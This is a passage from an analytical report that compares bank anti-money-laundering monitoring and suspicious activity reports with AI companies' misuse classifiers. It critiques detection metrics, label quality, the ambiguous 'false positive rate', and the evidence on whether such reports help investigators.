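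Under the existing rules, DNB's staff checked 51.5% of the test transactions to find the 147 that they reported. With the model, they could have found 95% of those 147 by checking 31.5% of the transactions, or 80% by checking 20.3%. Jullum and colleagues assumed that under the old system the bank would have needed 95% of its usual checks to find 95% of the reported transactions, and 80% of its checks to find 80%. On that assumption, the model would have reduced the number of checks by 36% for finding 95% of the reported transactions and by 51% for finding 80%.

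Those savings look less dramatic as numbers of flags, which follow from the published figures:

| | Bank's rules | Model at 95% recall | Model at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions flagged | 2,557 | about 1,565 | about 1,010 |
| Of which reported | 147 | about 140 | about 118 |
| Precision | 6% | 9% | 12% |

The model was clearly better than the rules, but around nine in ten of its flags were still on transactions the bank did not report.

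It is also unclear whether the model would still save staff work in normal use. A typical bank handles millions of transactions a day, and the test included only 2,410 ordinary ones. Jullum and colleagues expected slightly better results in production because ordinary transactions are easy to tell from reported ones. This seems right for the *share* of transactions that staff would have to check, but not necessarily for the *number*. Adding ordinary transactions to the test would not have changed how many alerts the bank's rules had raised, but the model would have flagged some of the added ones. If it flagged 1% of them, a bank with a million transactions a day would get 10,000 more flags every day.

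A bank can avoid this problem by using the model only to sort alerts its rules have already raised. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) takes this approach. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) follows a European bank that tried it. The bank's model scored alerts from some of the simpler rules and automatically closed the lowest-scoring ones, which reduced investigators' workload by about 20%. However, a model used this way cannot find anything the rules missed.

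Jullum and colleagues also showed that dismissed alerts help train a detector. When they left alerts the bank had not reported out of the training data, the share of transactions that staff would have to check to reach 95% recall rose from 31.5% to 37.3%. Leaving out ordinary transactions instead raised it to 45.2%. Keeping conversations that reviewers had cleared would probably also improve an AI company's detector, but the company would then be storing the chats of people it knew to be innocent.

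### Labels record suspicion, not guilt

The DNB model learned to predict which transactions the bank would report, not which ones were money laundering. A bank rarely finds out whether a suspect was guilty. Jullum and colleagues argue that predicting reports is acceptable because the law requires banks to report suspicions, not to prove crimes. That is a good defense of the model as a compliance tool, but a test against the bank's own reports cannot measure how many launderers the bank catches.

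The most serious problem is that the labels count offenders who never raised an alert as innocent. Suppose a bank has 1,000 launderers and its rules have led it to report 200 of them. A new model that finds 190 of those 200 and nobody else has a measured recall of 95% but a true recall of 19%. If another model found 300 launderers the rules had missed, the test would count all 300 as false positives. A model trained on such labels also learns to treat the behavior of undetected launderers as normal.

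The labels carry over the investigators' habits too. If investigators file defensively, a model that imitates them well will recommend defensive reports.

Banks could choose a different label, such as whether they closed the account. But the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper based on its members' experience, warns that there is "no gold standard for labels". A case that went further through the bank's process does not necessarily have a more accurate label. AI companies that train detectors on past bans or reviewers' decisions have the same problem, because a ban shows what a reviewer concluded, which may differ from what the user intended.

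### Simulated launderers

Researchers know exactly who the launderers are in simulated data because they planted them. Simulation also avoids the legal and privacy constraints on sharing bank records, which is why Britain's Financial Conduct Authority helped to build a data set for *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering*. But simulated data test a detector only on the kinds of laundering that researchers thought to plant.

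The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, used simulation in *Project Aurora* (2023) to test whether financial institutions would catch more launderers by combining their data. According to BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the simulation covered 29 institutions in six countries and more than 155,000 accounts. The benchmark was how well each institution did by applying rules to its own data.

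Machine learning on data pooled within each country found about 60% of the launderers. Pooling across borders raised this to about 75%, three times as many as under the benchmark, and produced 80% fewer false positives. A more private version, in which each institution kept its data and shared only updates to a common model, found slightly less than 70% of the launderers but reduced false positives by only 40%.

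These headline figures combine the effect of pooling with the effect of replacing rules with machine learning. Lucinity, an anti-money-laundering software firm that took part, also helped create the test. Its *Charting a New Course Against FinCrime* attributes the construction of the data set to the company's own "deep understanding". BIS called for real-world pilots, and in July 2025 it was launching a second phase with that aim.

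*Project Hertha*, a 2025 project by BIS and the Bank of England, gives a better idea of what pooling adds, because the banks in its baseline already used machine learning. It simulated 1.8 million accounts, 1% of them illicit, and 2,000 laundering schemes following ten patterns. Banks working alone identified 44% of illicit accounts when they flagged the riskiest 1% of all accounts. Adding risk scores from the payment system, which sees transfers between banks, raised this to 49%. The two projects used different data, but the small gain in Hertha suggests that much of Aurora's improvement may have come from replacing crude rules.

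Hertha also tested how much detectors depend on past examples. The banks' recall was 52% for laundering patterns that appeared in the training data, but 33% for new ones. Models that used no labels and simply flagged unusual accounts found about 6% of illicit accounts, and 92% to 95% of their flags were wrong. This is discouraging for Javadi and colleagues' proposal to find unforeseen AI misuse by looking for customers with unusual usage, since most such customers are presumably not misusing the system.

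### Judging whole accounts

*TRACK* (Lim, Tae and colleagues), a paper for a February 2027 conference, tested user-level monitoring on simulated and real data. An account may contain one suspicious transfer among hundreds of ordinary ones, and a detector that starts by averaging them can lose the signal. TRACK instead turns each transaction into a list of numbers and keeps the highest value in each position across all of the account's transactions, so one strange transfer can still stand out. The training labels show only whether an account had at least one flagged transaction in a given period, not which transaction it was.

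Lim and colleagues report average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. On three simulated data sets, TRACK beat the best competing method that used the same labels by 0.16 to 0.26. On a real interbank network of about 453,000 accounts, its lead was only 0.02 (0.67 against 0.65 for XGBoost). When each method could raise 1,000 alerts on this network, TRACK found 27.1% of the 2,723 flagged accounts and its strongest competitor found 27.6%. The most that 1,000 alerts could find was 37%, and about 740 of TRACK's alerts were right. This is only one real network, but it suggests that simulated data can exaggerate the benefits of a new method.

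Another of their experiments is relevant to the worry that user-level monitoring will wrongly flag heavy users. Lim and colleagues gave TRACK more and more of the innocent accounts' ordinary transactions without changing the threshold for a flag. Its false positive rate stayed low and did not rise steadily. So a well-designed detector may be less prone to this problem than a simple count of warning signs. They caution that they built the account labels from transaction flags and that their results are not evidence from deployment.

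### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Published claims about bank monitoring are often hard to interpret because "false positive rate" has two meanings. In statistics, it is the share of innocent cases that a system flags. In banking, people often use it for the share of flags that are wrong, which is 100% minus precision.

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) provides enough detail to calculate both. It tested detectors on 1.4 million simulated transactions, of which 1,697 were laundering. The baseline was a crude set of rules that flagged very large transactions and those between banks in different places. It was compared with LightGBM, a tree-based method similar to XGBoost.

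| | Rules | LightGBM, strict threshold | LightGBM, top 5% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions flagged | 152,464 | 72 | about 71,300 |
| Recall | 31% | 3.8% | 34% |
| Share of innocent transactions flagged | 10.7% | 0.0006% | 5.0% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 99.7% | 11% | 99.2% |

The rules have a false positive rate of 10.7% if the term means the share of legitimate activity that is flagged, or 99.7% if it means the share of flags that are wrong. The model's 5.0% in the last column uses the first definition. Comparing it with the rules' 99.7% would make the model seem to have almost solved the problem, when more than 99% of its flags would still be wrong.

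Nahimana and Gaba say that their model reduces investigators' workload by roughly three orders of magnitude. That reduction is at the strict threshold, where the model misses 96% of the laundering. The last column is a fairer comparison because recall there is about the same as under the rules. There the model halves the number of flags, which is a useful but much smaller reduction.

Even official reports mix up the two meanings of "false positive rate". BIS describes one setting in Project Hertha as having "a false positive rate of 73% (precision of 27%)". The two figures add to 100%, so the 73% must be the share of flags that were wrong. Since 1% of the accounts were illicit and recall was 51%, the system flagged only about 1.4% of innocent accounts. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) similarly raises the problem of a "high false positive rate" and then reports precision. *Fighting Money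 Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* is clearer and says that over 98% of *alarms* can be false positives.

This confusion affects a claim in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025). Citing an earlier study, the paper says that a combination of three models had "false positives below 3%, compared to >95% in rule-based systems". The 95% is almost certainly the share of alerts that were false, since no bank could operate rules that flagged 95% of innocent transactions. If the 3% is the share of innocent transactions that were flagged, the two numbers are not comparable and the new system may be no better than the old one. For example, if one in 1,000 transactions is illicit, a system that catches 90% of those and flags 3% of innocent transactions is wrong in 97% of its flags.

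The review also gives the new system an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines precision and recall, and a score this high requires a precision of at least 83%. So the 3% may be a share of alerts after all, which would make the comparison fair. But a system that flagged close to 3% of innocent transactions could also reach this score if laundering made up more than 13% of the test data. Laundering makes up about 0.1% of Nahimana and Gaba's data set, which they consider realistic. Without knowing how the 3% is defined and how much of the test data was laundering, readers can learn little from the claim about how the system would perform in a bank.

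Other claims of large improvements leave out even more:

- *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, passes on a claim that AI reduced false positives by 30% and improved "high-risk detection" by 25%. It does not give the recall or test data alongside these figures. A bank could eliminate 30% of its false positives by deleting 30% of its alerts at random.
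- The same review summarizes the DNB study as a 51% cut in manual reviews with 80% of suspicious cases detected. It does not mention that the bank's own rules had flagged every one of those cases.
- Oracle's *Anti–Money Laundering AI Explained* cites McKinsey for improvements of "up to 40%" in identifying suspicious activity. Oracle, which sells such software, also promises "substantially" fewer false positives but attaches no number to the promise.

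These claims may be true, but to judge them a reader would need to know the recall before and after the change, how common offenders were in the test, and who decided which alerts were false.

### Classifiers for AI misuse

For some of their misuse classifiers, AI companies usually measure recall on attacks that testers or models have written, and false positives on samples of real traffic.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that check users' prompts and the chatbot's answers, mainly to block help with chemical and similar weapons. Anthropic wrote rules on permitted and forbidden content, had language models generate examples from them, and trained the classifiers on those examples. In a test of 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised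 the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, Anthropic changed its classifiers to judge each answer in the context of the conversation instead of in isolation, and added a first round of screening by a classifier that uses less compute than the one after it. The refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05%, or one in 2,000. This is roughly the false positive rate if nearly everyone in the sample was innocent, but nobody had labelled the conversations to confirm that.

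OpenAI reported recall for a similar safeguard in its April 2025 system card (the safety report released with the models) for o3 and o4-mini. Testers spent about 1,000 hours trying to obtain dangerous biological information, and a simulation of the company's monitor blocked 98.7% of the conversations they had marked unsafe.

These error rates are far lower than those of the DNB model, which flagged about 30% of the unreported transactions at 95% recall. The difference is probably due more to the task than to better engineering. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are recognizable from the text alone, while a laundered payment can look identical to a legitimate one. The labels are also easier to get right, because the classifier has to judge what a message contains, not what its author has done.

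But the same advantages make the results a poor guide to other kinds of monitoring. The tests cover single exchanges or conversations, and the companies respond by withholding an answer. None of the tests measures how well a company can identify a *user* who is planning an attack, which is the judgment behind a police referral. A company may have a precise filter for chemistry and a very imprecise one for violent intent.

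Recall is also uncertain because the attacks come from paid testers or models. Real offenders may be less skilled and so easier to catch, or they may ask in ways no tester thought of. Aurora has a similar limitation, since its detectors looked for launderers the project invented.

### Patterns across accounts

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool for finding patterns that can't be seen in any single conversation. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. For general research on how people use Claude, Clio discards groups with too few users, to protect their privacy. Analysts see the remaining groups, not the conversations.

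Clio helped Anthropic discover a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The coordinated activity broke the rules even though no individual conversation did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. The case for pooling data in Aurora is similar, since analysts can detect some schemes only by looking at many accounts together.

Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by subject, but it doesn't measure the share of misuse that Clio catches. Because Clio groups similar conversations, it should work best against coordinated or common abuse. The conversations of a lone person planning a crime would probably not form a group.

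The tool also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's existing classifiers, which had flagged job seekers asking for help with their own résumés and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. Grouping flags this way may help find false alarms with little work, because one analyst can recognize a whole category of innocent users at once.

### From the test set to live use

Once a detector is running, a company can measure its precision by reviewing the flags, but it cannot directly measure recall because it does not know whom it has missed. The Dutch Banking Association recommends investigating a sample of customers who scored too low for an alert. These samples tend to be small because analysts are busy, and the reviews are often quicker than normal investigations. If a bank with five million customers checked 1,000 of them and found nothing, it could still be missing up to about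 15,000 suspicious customers, at 95% confidence. To estimate recall, an AI company would have to read the conversations of people who had given it no reason for suspicion.

Automation can also stop a bank from getting new labels. When a model closes an alert, no investigator normally looks at it, so the bank wouldn't learn if the model was wrong. The bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied had a dedicated team to check the alerts its model had closed, but an investigator there still saw a risk of having to reopen some of them later during other cases.

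Performance measured on old data may not last either. The DNB test covered six months, and Nahimana and Gaba's simulation covered about ten. Criminals change their methods, and the Dutch Banking Association advises banks to retrain models periodically, for instance every year, even if performance has not declined. Chatbots change faster than bank accounts, and each new model may attract new harmful and harmless uses.

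A fixed data set also cannot show how people respond to being watched. Some launderers may give up and others may move to a bank with weaker controls, but in the test data they all behave as they did before the detector existed. Innocent chatbot users may react too, for example by no longer asking about suicide or abuse for fear of being reported. They would not appear among the false positives, because they would never send the message.

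## What audits, surveys and outcome studies found about suspicious activity reports

A bank's work on a suspicion is largely finished once it files a report, but the report is useful only if an investigator acts on it. Banks, auditors and investigators have all published figures on what happens after filing. In one survey, about 4% of suspicious activity reports (SARs) led to an inquiry from law enforcement. In another set of figures, nearly nine in ten criminal investigations concerned someone named in a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act. Both can be true because the first figure is a share of reports and the second is a share of investigations.

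### From alert to police inquiry

The 4% comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 of its members about their activity in 2017. Each had roughly $50 billion or more in assets. The institute lobbies for large banks and ran the survey to support its case that the current rules are "outdated and misaligned".

The 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Some of the banks kept records of inquiries from law enforcement, and at the median one of these, 4% of SARs led to an inquiry. If the same rate applied to all 19 banks, about 25,600 SARs would have led to an inquiry, or one for every 625 alerts. This estimate is rough because the institute does not say how many banks kept such records, and the median bank's rate may differ from the overall rate.

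A lobby has an obvious motive to publish a low number, but the more important problem is that counting inquiries misses some reports that the police use. A bank learns that the police are interested only when someone contacts it, for example to ask for supporting documents. An investigator who finds everything they need in the SAR in FinCEN's database won't call the bank. An inquiry can also come years after the report. So the 4% is probably closer to a minimum than to a good estimate of the share of reports that get used. It doesn't measure precision either, because the police may inquire about a customer who turns out to be innocent.

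Government counts are much higher. FinCEN told GAO, for an audit published in 2020, that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs. The FBI said that its software searches every one. Teams of federal, state and local investigators covering all 94 federal judicial districts also meet regularly to review the SARs from their areas. This suggests that Baer was too pessimistic about how often investigators read SARs. But FinCEN's system only records whether someone viewed or downloaded a report, and that person may have closed it after a minute. Taken together, these numbers most likely mean that software scans every SAR, someone opens most of them, and only a few lead to a call to the bank.

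The Bank Policy Institute's survey also shows that some of the banks' risk labels are weak evidence about an individual customer. The banks classed about 2.36 million customers as "high risk". At the median bank, roughly 6% of these customers were the subject of a SAR, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3%. Screening for people under sanctions was even less productive. The median share of true matches was 0.00004%, or four in ten million, and some banks found no true matches among their customers.

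### Staff time per report

The 19 banks employed over 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance and spent about $2.4 billion on it. Those figures cover identity checks and cash reports as well as SARs. GAO separated out the cost of SARs at 11 banks and credit unions, which it chose for variety and which do not represent the whole industry. Their average cost per SAR in 2018 ranged from about $300 to almost $18,000.

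The cheapest reports came from a community bank that mostly reported structuring (splitting deposits to avoid reporting requirements), and each case took its staff less than two hours. The most expensive came from a smaller bank that filed only two SARs all year, both about possible fraud involving older customers, and spent about 80 hours on each. The smaller bank was not necessarily less efficient, and its two reports may well have been more useful than a dozen routine ones about structuring.

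Banks spend most of their SAR compliance money on activity they never report. GAO found that monitoring transactions and investigating alerts accounted for about 83% of the cost, and completing and filing the reports for only 7%. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs. GAO put its cost at $4,088 per SAR, which works out to about $5 per alert. That pays for a few minutes of an employee's time, so the bank must have dismissed nearly all its alerts very quickly.

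At $5 per flag, the chatbot company in the earlier example could review its million flagged users for about $5 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. But a few minutes of review, though enough to see that a cash deposit came from a house sale, may not be enough to tell whether someone who writes about killing a colleague means it.

### Why 4% and 89% can both be true

The high figures come from IRS Criminal Investigation, the branch of the US tax agency that pursues tax crimes and money laundering. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 88.6% of the investigations the branch opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing on the main subject. 79.7% had a SAR, and 66.8% had a currency transaction report (CTR), the automatic report on large cash transactions. But only 11.7% of investigations began with a filing. Of these, 89.3% began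 with a SAR, so SARs started about 10% of the branch's cases.

The Bank Policy Institute's 4% is a share of reports, while the IRS's 88.6% is a share of cases. Suppose that banks file 1,000 reports in a year and that investigators open 25 cases. In 22 of the cases, the suspect appears in at least one report, and these suspects appear in 40 reports between them. Three of the cases began because someone read a report. This gives the following shares:

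- 40 of 1,000 reports (4%) named someone under investigation.
- 22 of 25 cases (88%) had a report on the suspect.
- 3 of 25 cases (12%) began with a report.

If the banks filed another 1,000 reports, all on innocent people, the first share would fall to 2% and the other two would stay the same. Investigators could still say that 88% of their cases had a report, even though the banks had reported twice as many people without any added benefit.

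The FBI's figures show the same contrast. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* gives, for five FBI programs, the share of active investigations linked to a suspicious activity report (SAR) or currency transaction report (CTR) and the number of SARs that included the program's subjects.

| FBI program | Active investigations linked to a SAR or CTR | SARs that included its subjects |
|---|---|---|
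| Organized crime drug enforcement | 47.6% | 2,173 |
| Complex financial crime | 38.8% | 14,167 |
| Transnational organized crime (foreign terrorist organizations) | 32.8% | 1,166 |
| Public corruption | 27.4% | 1,990 |
| International terrorism | 15.1% | 636 |

In these programs, between 15% and 48% of investigations had a link to a SAR. But only about 20,000 SARs included one of the subjects, or about 0.4% of the 4.8 million that financial institutions filed that year by FinCEN's count. (Thomson Reuters's lower figure of 4.1 million for 2025 presumably uses a different basis.) Other agencies use SARs too, so the share that helps anybody must be higher.

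The FBI's shares are also much lower than the IRS's 88.6%. This is to be expected, because IRS Criminal Investigation deals almost entirely with financial crime. GAO found that IRS Criminal Investigation staff used the reports to start and conduct investigations more often than staff at the five other agencies it surveyed. Terrorism, where the FBI's share is lowest, is the crime in the table that most resembles the violence AI companies worry about. An attack can cost very little, so a bank may see nothing unusual.

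### What a filing on a suspect proves

Even for the IRS, finding reports on 88.6% of suspects is less impressive than it sounds, because the agency gives no figure for comparable people it did not investigate. Financial institutions filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) in fiscal 2025, and a restaurant owner who deposits the week's takings can accumulate dozens without doing anything wrong. If two-thirds of all owners of cash businesses had a CTR, then finding one for two-thirds of suspects would not help investigators distinguish suspects from other owners.

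Investigations probably prompted some of the reports on suspects, because a bank that receives a subpoena about a customer will often look at the account and may then file a SAR. The IRS also publishes a 98% conviction rate for prosecutions that had filings on the subject between 2023 and 2025, but it does not give the rate for cases without them, and federal prosecutors win most of their cases anyway.

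AI companies will face similar questions whenever an attacker turns out to have used a chatbot. Chatbots are so widely used that many attackers will have used one, including some who never mentioned their plans to it. Finding an attacker's account afterwards, or even an old flag on it, does not show that the company could have distinguished the attacker from everyone else with a similar flag.

The share of cases that began with a filing, 11.7%, is better evidence of what reporting adds, but it isn't conclusive. Some of those suspects would have been found another way, and some investigations that began in other ways may have succeeded only because of a SAR.

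### What the users think

The people who use the reports value them. For its 2020 audit, GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and about 57% replied. An estimated 72% of those who had conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used Bank Secrecy Act reports. Some 93% of the people who used the reports to start investigations had at least occasionally found one that identified a potential subject or network. At least 74% of users said that they had no other source for the information or that the alternative took more steps.

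Use of the reports varied a lot by type of crime. Among people who worked on each type, 89% used the reports for fraud, 86% for money laundering, 74% for drug trafficking, 27% for human trafficking and 14% for the spread of weapons of mass destruction. GAO suggests that staff working on the last two may not know the reports well, and that they had trouble finding relevant ones before 2018, when FinCEN gave human trafficking its own category on the SAR form.

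Reports can also help people who are under suspicion. An estimated 61% of investigators who used them had at least occasionally found one that helped them drop someone from an investigation or narrow its scope.

These are good reasons to think the database is useful, but the survey did not measure how many irrelevant reports people had to read before finding a relevant one. Respondents reported whether they had found relevant reports, and "occasionally" counted as a yes. An investigator who finds one valuable SAR a year among a thousand useless ones would give the same answer as someone who finds one every week.

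FinCEN's own survey for fiscal 2025 has the same limit and a weaker sample. About 1,400 users of its search tool responded. Of those who query the data, 91% found the results valuable for detecting and deterring crime, and 86% said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination. According to a footnote, the response rate was below 80%, and FinCEN did not analyze whether nonrespondents differed from respondents.

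Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants Congress to repeal the Bank Secrecy Act, Anthony (2026) criticizes the survey in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*. One objection is that investigators get the reports for free, so they will naturally say they value them. This seems right, and it means that high satisfaction among investigators can't show that the reports justify their cost to banks and customers.

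The 86% is compatible with the IRS's finding that under 12% of its cases began with a filing, although Anthony also argues that the two contradict each other. The 86% is a share of people, while the 12% is a share of cases. If every investigator opened ten cases a year and began one of them from a SAR, 100% of investigators would have used a SAR to open a case, but only 10% of cases would have begun that way.

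The number in Anthony's title also needs correcting. Anthony estimates from earlier years that IRS Criminal Investigation opened 2,631 cases in 2025 and says that about 275 originated from a Bank Secrecy Act report. But 275 is the number that began with a SAR, and the number that began with any Bank Secrecy Act report is 308 (11.7% of 2,631). Anthony compares the 275 cases with all 28.7 million filings, three-quarters of which are CTRs that institutions must file whether or not they suspect anything. Comparing them with the 4.8 million SARs gives about one IRS case for every 17,500 SARs. That yield is still tiny, but it excludes cases begun by the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the police.

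Anthony's strongest argument is that if investigators mostly use bank reports after they already suspect someone, they could get the records with a warrant, and banks would not need to report millions of other people. Investigators would have to know which bank to ask, but the government can already find that out without these reports. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, agencies can ask FinCEN to send a suspect's name to financial institutions, which then search their records. According to FinCEN, agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and other subjects in fiscal 2025 and received 64,259 positive responses.

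This kind of search still happens without a warrant, but it starts from a named suspect. It cannot replace the SARs that reveal a crime nobody knew about, and IRS figures suggest that those SARs start about one case in ten. AI companies have a similar choice between answering legal requests about particular suspects and searching everyone's conversations for new suspects. The case for searching everyone's conversations depends on how many of the people the companies find would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

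### Missing records of results

Better data on outcomes would settle some of these disputes. In January 2021, Congress passed a defense law that requires the Justice Department to report every year on how agencies use bank reports, including how often the reports contribute to arrests and convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that none of the agencies the department contacted had supplied these statistics. The department's first annual report consisted of descriptions, plus numbers that FinCEN already had. It left out two agencies that tracked some of their use of the reports, because the department had no procedure for following up on its requests.

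The value of suspicious activity reports (SARs) is difficult to measure, partly because investigators use many sources at once and can't easily say what any single report contributed. Secrecy makes this worse. GAO explained in its 2020 audit that an investigator may learn about a bank account from a SAR, obtain the account records by subpoena, and give the prosecutor only the records. The prosecutor may never know that a SAR existed.

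GAO has since marked both of its recommendations to the Justice Department as implemented. The department surveyed its agencies on what they could record, and its second annual report contained more statistics. FinCEN's review of fiscal 2025 goes further and counts FBI subjects "tied to" bank reports, of whom 5,957 were arrested, 4,727 indicted and 2,795 convicted. The review does not define "tied to" or estimate how many of these people the FBI would have caught anyway. It also does not count the people whom agencies investigated because of a SAR and then cleared, a number needed to calculate how often the reports point at the wrong person.

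### Automatic cash reports

The evidence on CTRs is clearer because FinCEN can track which ones people open. Financial institutions filed about 167 million CTRs from fiscal 2014 to 2023. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal during that time.

Some federal agencies download the reports into their own systems, where FinCEN cannot see how they use them, so the 5.4% figure understates total use. GAO therefore made a second count that included those systems, and found that in 2023 agencies accessed less than 3% of the CTRs filed over the ten years. Neither count is complete, because the first covers the whole decade but leaves out agencies' own systems, and the second covers only one year of use. Still, it seems safe to conclude that nobody has ever looked at the great majority of these reports.

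The threshold explains much of this. The Treasury set it at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, so reports that once covered unusually large sums now cover fairly ordinary business. The equivalent threshold in 2023 was about $72,880. GAO calculated that indexing the threshold to inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

IRS Criminal Investigation defends the smaller reports. In a February press release, the IRS (2026) points out that in nearly half of its new investigations, the main subject had a CTR below $20,000. This is a share of cases, while GAO's figures are shares of reports, so both can be right. The IRS's figure also overstates what investigators would lose under a higher threshold, because many of these subjects presumably had SARs or larger CTRs too.

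An automatic report is less of an accusation than a SAR, and an unread one does the customer little direct harm. But even unread reports cost money to produce and leave personal details in a government database. This matters for proposals that AI companies keep or hand over more records in case the police need them one day, because police have not needed most of the records collected from banks.

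### Evidence from Britain and the rest of Europe

European figures are similar. *From Suspicion to Action*, a 2017 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, found that authorities in the EU investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006. This is an average across countries that differ widely, and Britain and the Netherlands alone received about two-thirds of the reports. For a 2017 study of six countries published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, Maxwell and Artingstall interviewed officials, who estimated that 80% to 90% of reports were of no immediate value to active investigations. Such reports can still become useful later.

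These studies look at what investigators did. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2019), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, read the suspicious activity reports themselves. It called this the first independent analysis of its kind in the UK.

Britain has ordinary SARs, which resemble American ones, and requests for consent. Bank staff can commit a crime by handling money they suspect is criminal, but they are protected if they first ask the UK's financial intelligence unit for consent. The customer's transaction is on hold while they wait. The Law Commission read 536 consent requests from five separate weekdays and 100 ordinary reports that the intelligence unit had picked at random.

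| | Consent requests | Ordinary reports |
|---|---|---|
| Did not show a suspicion | 15% | 13% |
| Showed reasonable grounds for suspicion | about 53% | 32% |
| Concerned less than £1,000 | about 22% | 9% |

Under British case law, a person only has to think there is a "possibility, which is more than fanciful" that money is criminal for this to count as suspicion. About one report in seven did not meet even this test. Two-thirds of the ordinary reports gave no reasonable grounds for suspicion, although the sample of 100 was small. The law did not always require such grounds, so most of these reports were legal.

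This is some of the best direct evidence for defensive reporting, which Takáts's model predicts when penalties are one-sided. British bank staff have a stronger motive to report defensively than American banks do because they can be personally prosecuted. But the study measured only what staff wrote, and a vague report can still name a real criminal. The Law Commission acknowledges that it could not ask investigators whether the reports were useful and recommends that future reviews do so.

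Between April 2017 and March 2018, banks and others made 22,619 consent requests about money laundering. The authorities refused 1,291 of them, or 5.7%, but later reversed 440 of those refusals, leaving 851, or just under 4% of all requests. They also closed 2,015 requests as seriously deficient. Customers could wait up to seven working days for an answer, and a refusal could extend the freeze by another 31 days or longer. As in the United States, secrecy rules limit what the bank may tell them.

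The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, estimated that SARs contributed to around 7,900 investigations and 1,400 convictions a year in the UK, according to the Law Commission. That is fewer than two investigations per 100 reports, based on about 464,000 reports a year. The estimate includes only cases where money laundering was the sole or main offense, so it leaves out SARs that helped solve a fraud or find a missing person.

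Two former police detectives and the criminologist Michael Levi warned the Law Commission against reading too much into such numbers. They argued that SARs had produced excellent results that agencies never reported back, and that research and regular case reviews would be a better response than cutting off the supply of reports. That's reasonable, but the missing records would also hide poor results. The government accepted 13 of the Law Commission's 19 recommendations at least in part, according to the Home Office's *Response to Law Commission review of the SARs regime* (2024).

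### How much criminal money do the authorities seize?

The figures so far don't show whether monitoring reduces crime. One common approach is to compare the money authorities seize with the money criminals make. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Pol (2020) calls anti-money-laundering possibly the world's least effective policy experiment and puts its effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1%. Pol also calculated that compliance costs are more than 100 times the amount authorities recover. Pol's earlier paper *Uncomfortable truths?* concluded that seizures "hardly constitute a rounding error" in criminals' accounts, but warned that some of the data were "poorly substantiated".

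The amount of criminal money is a guess, as critics often point out, but this uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion that only a small share is seized. The UN estimated that $1.6 trillion was laundered in 2009, with a range from about 2% to 4% of the world economy. Seizing 0.2% of $1.6 trillion would mean seizing about $3.2 billion. If the true total were half as large, the same seizures would be 0.4% of it, and if it were twice as large, 0.1%. The uncertainty matters much more for claims about trends, because such rough estimates can't show whether a reform raised the share from 0.2% to 0.3%.

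A better objection is that seizures measure only part of what monitoring is meant to do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that launderers charge criminals 10% of their proceeds, and that bank monitoring raises the fee to 15% by making the work riskier. On $1.6 trillion, the extra fee would cost criminals $80 billion a year, 25 times as much as the seizures, and none of it would appear in seizure statistics. If monitoring scared every launderer away from the banks, the banks would hold no laundered money to seize. The seizure estimates therefore show that the authorities rarely take criminals' money, but not whether monitoring makes crime less profitable.

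### Does monitoring reduce crime?

Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, argue that nobody knows whether the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing work, because hardly anyone has tried to find out. There are no credible estimates of how much money criminals launder, worldwide or in any country, or of most of the serious harms the rules are meant to prevent, so it is impossible to check whether laundering or those harms have fallen. FATF inspects countries and rates how effective their systems are, but Levi and colleagues do not regard this as evaluation in the normal sense, which would measure how well a policy achieves its goals.

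Some economists have tried to get around the missing data by comparing places or periods with stricter and looser rules. Chong and López-de-Silanes, in *Money Laundering and Its Regulation*, compared more than 80 countries and found that those with tougher rules tended to have less laundering. But they had to use proxies for laundering, and countries that pass strict banking laws probably also have better police and less corruption, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the laws.

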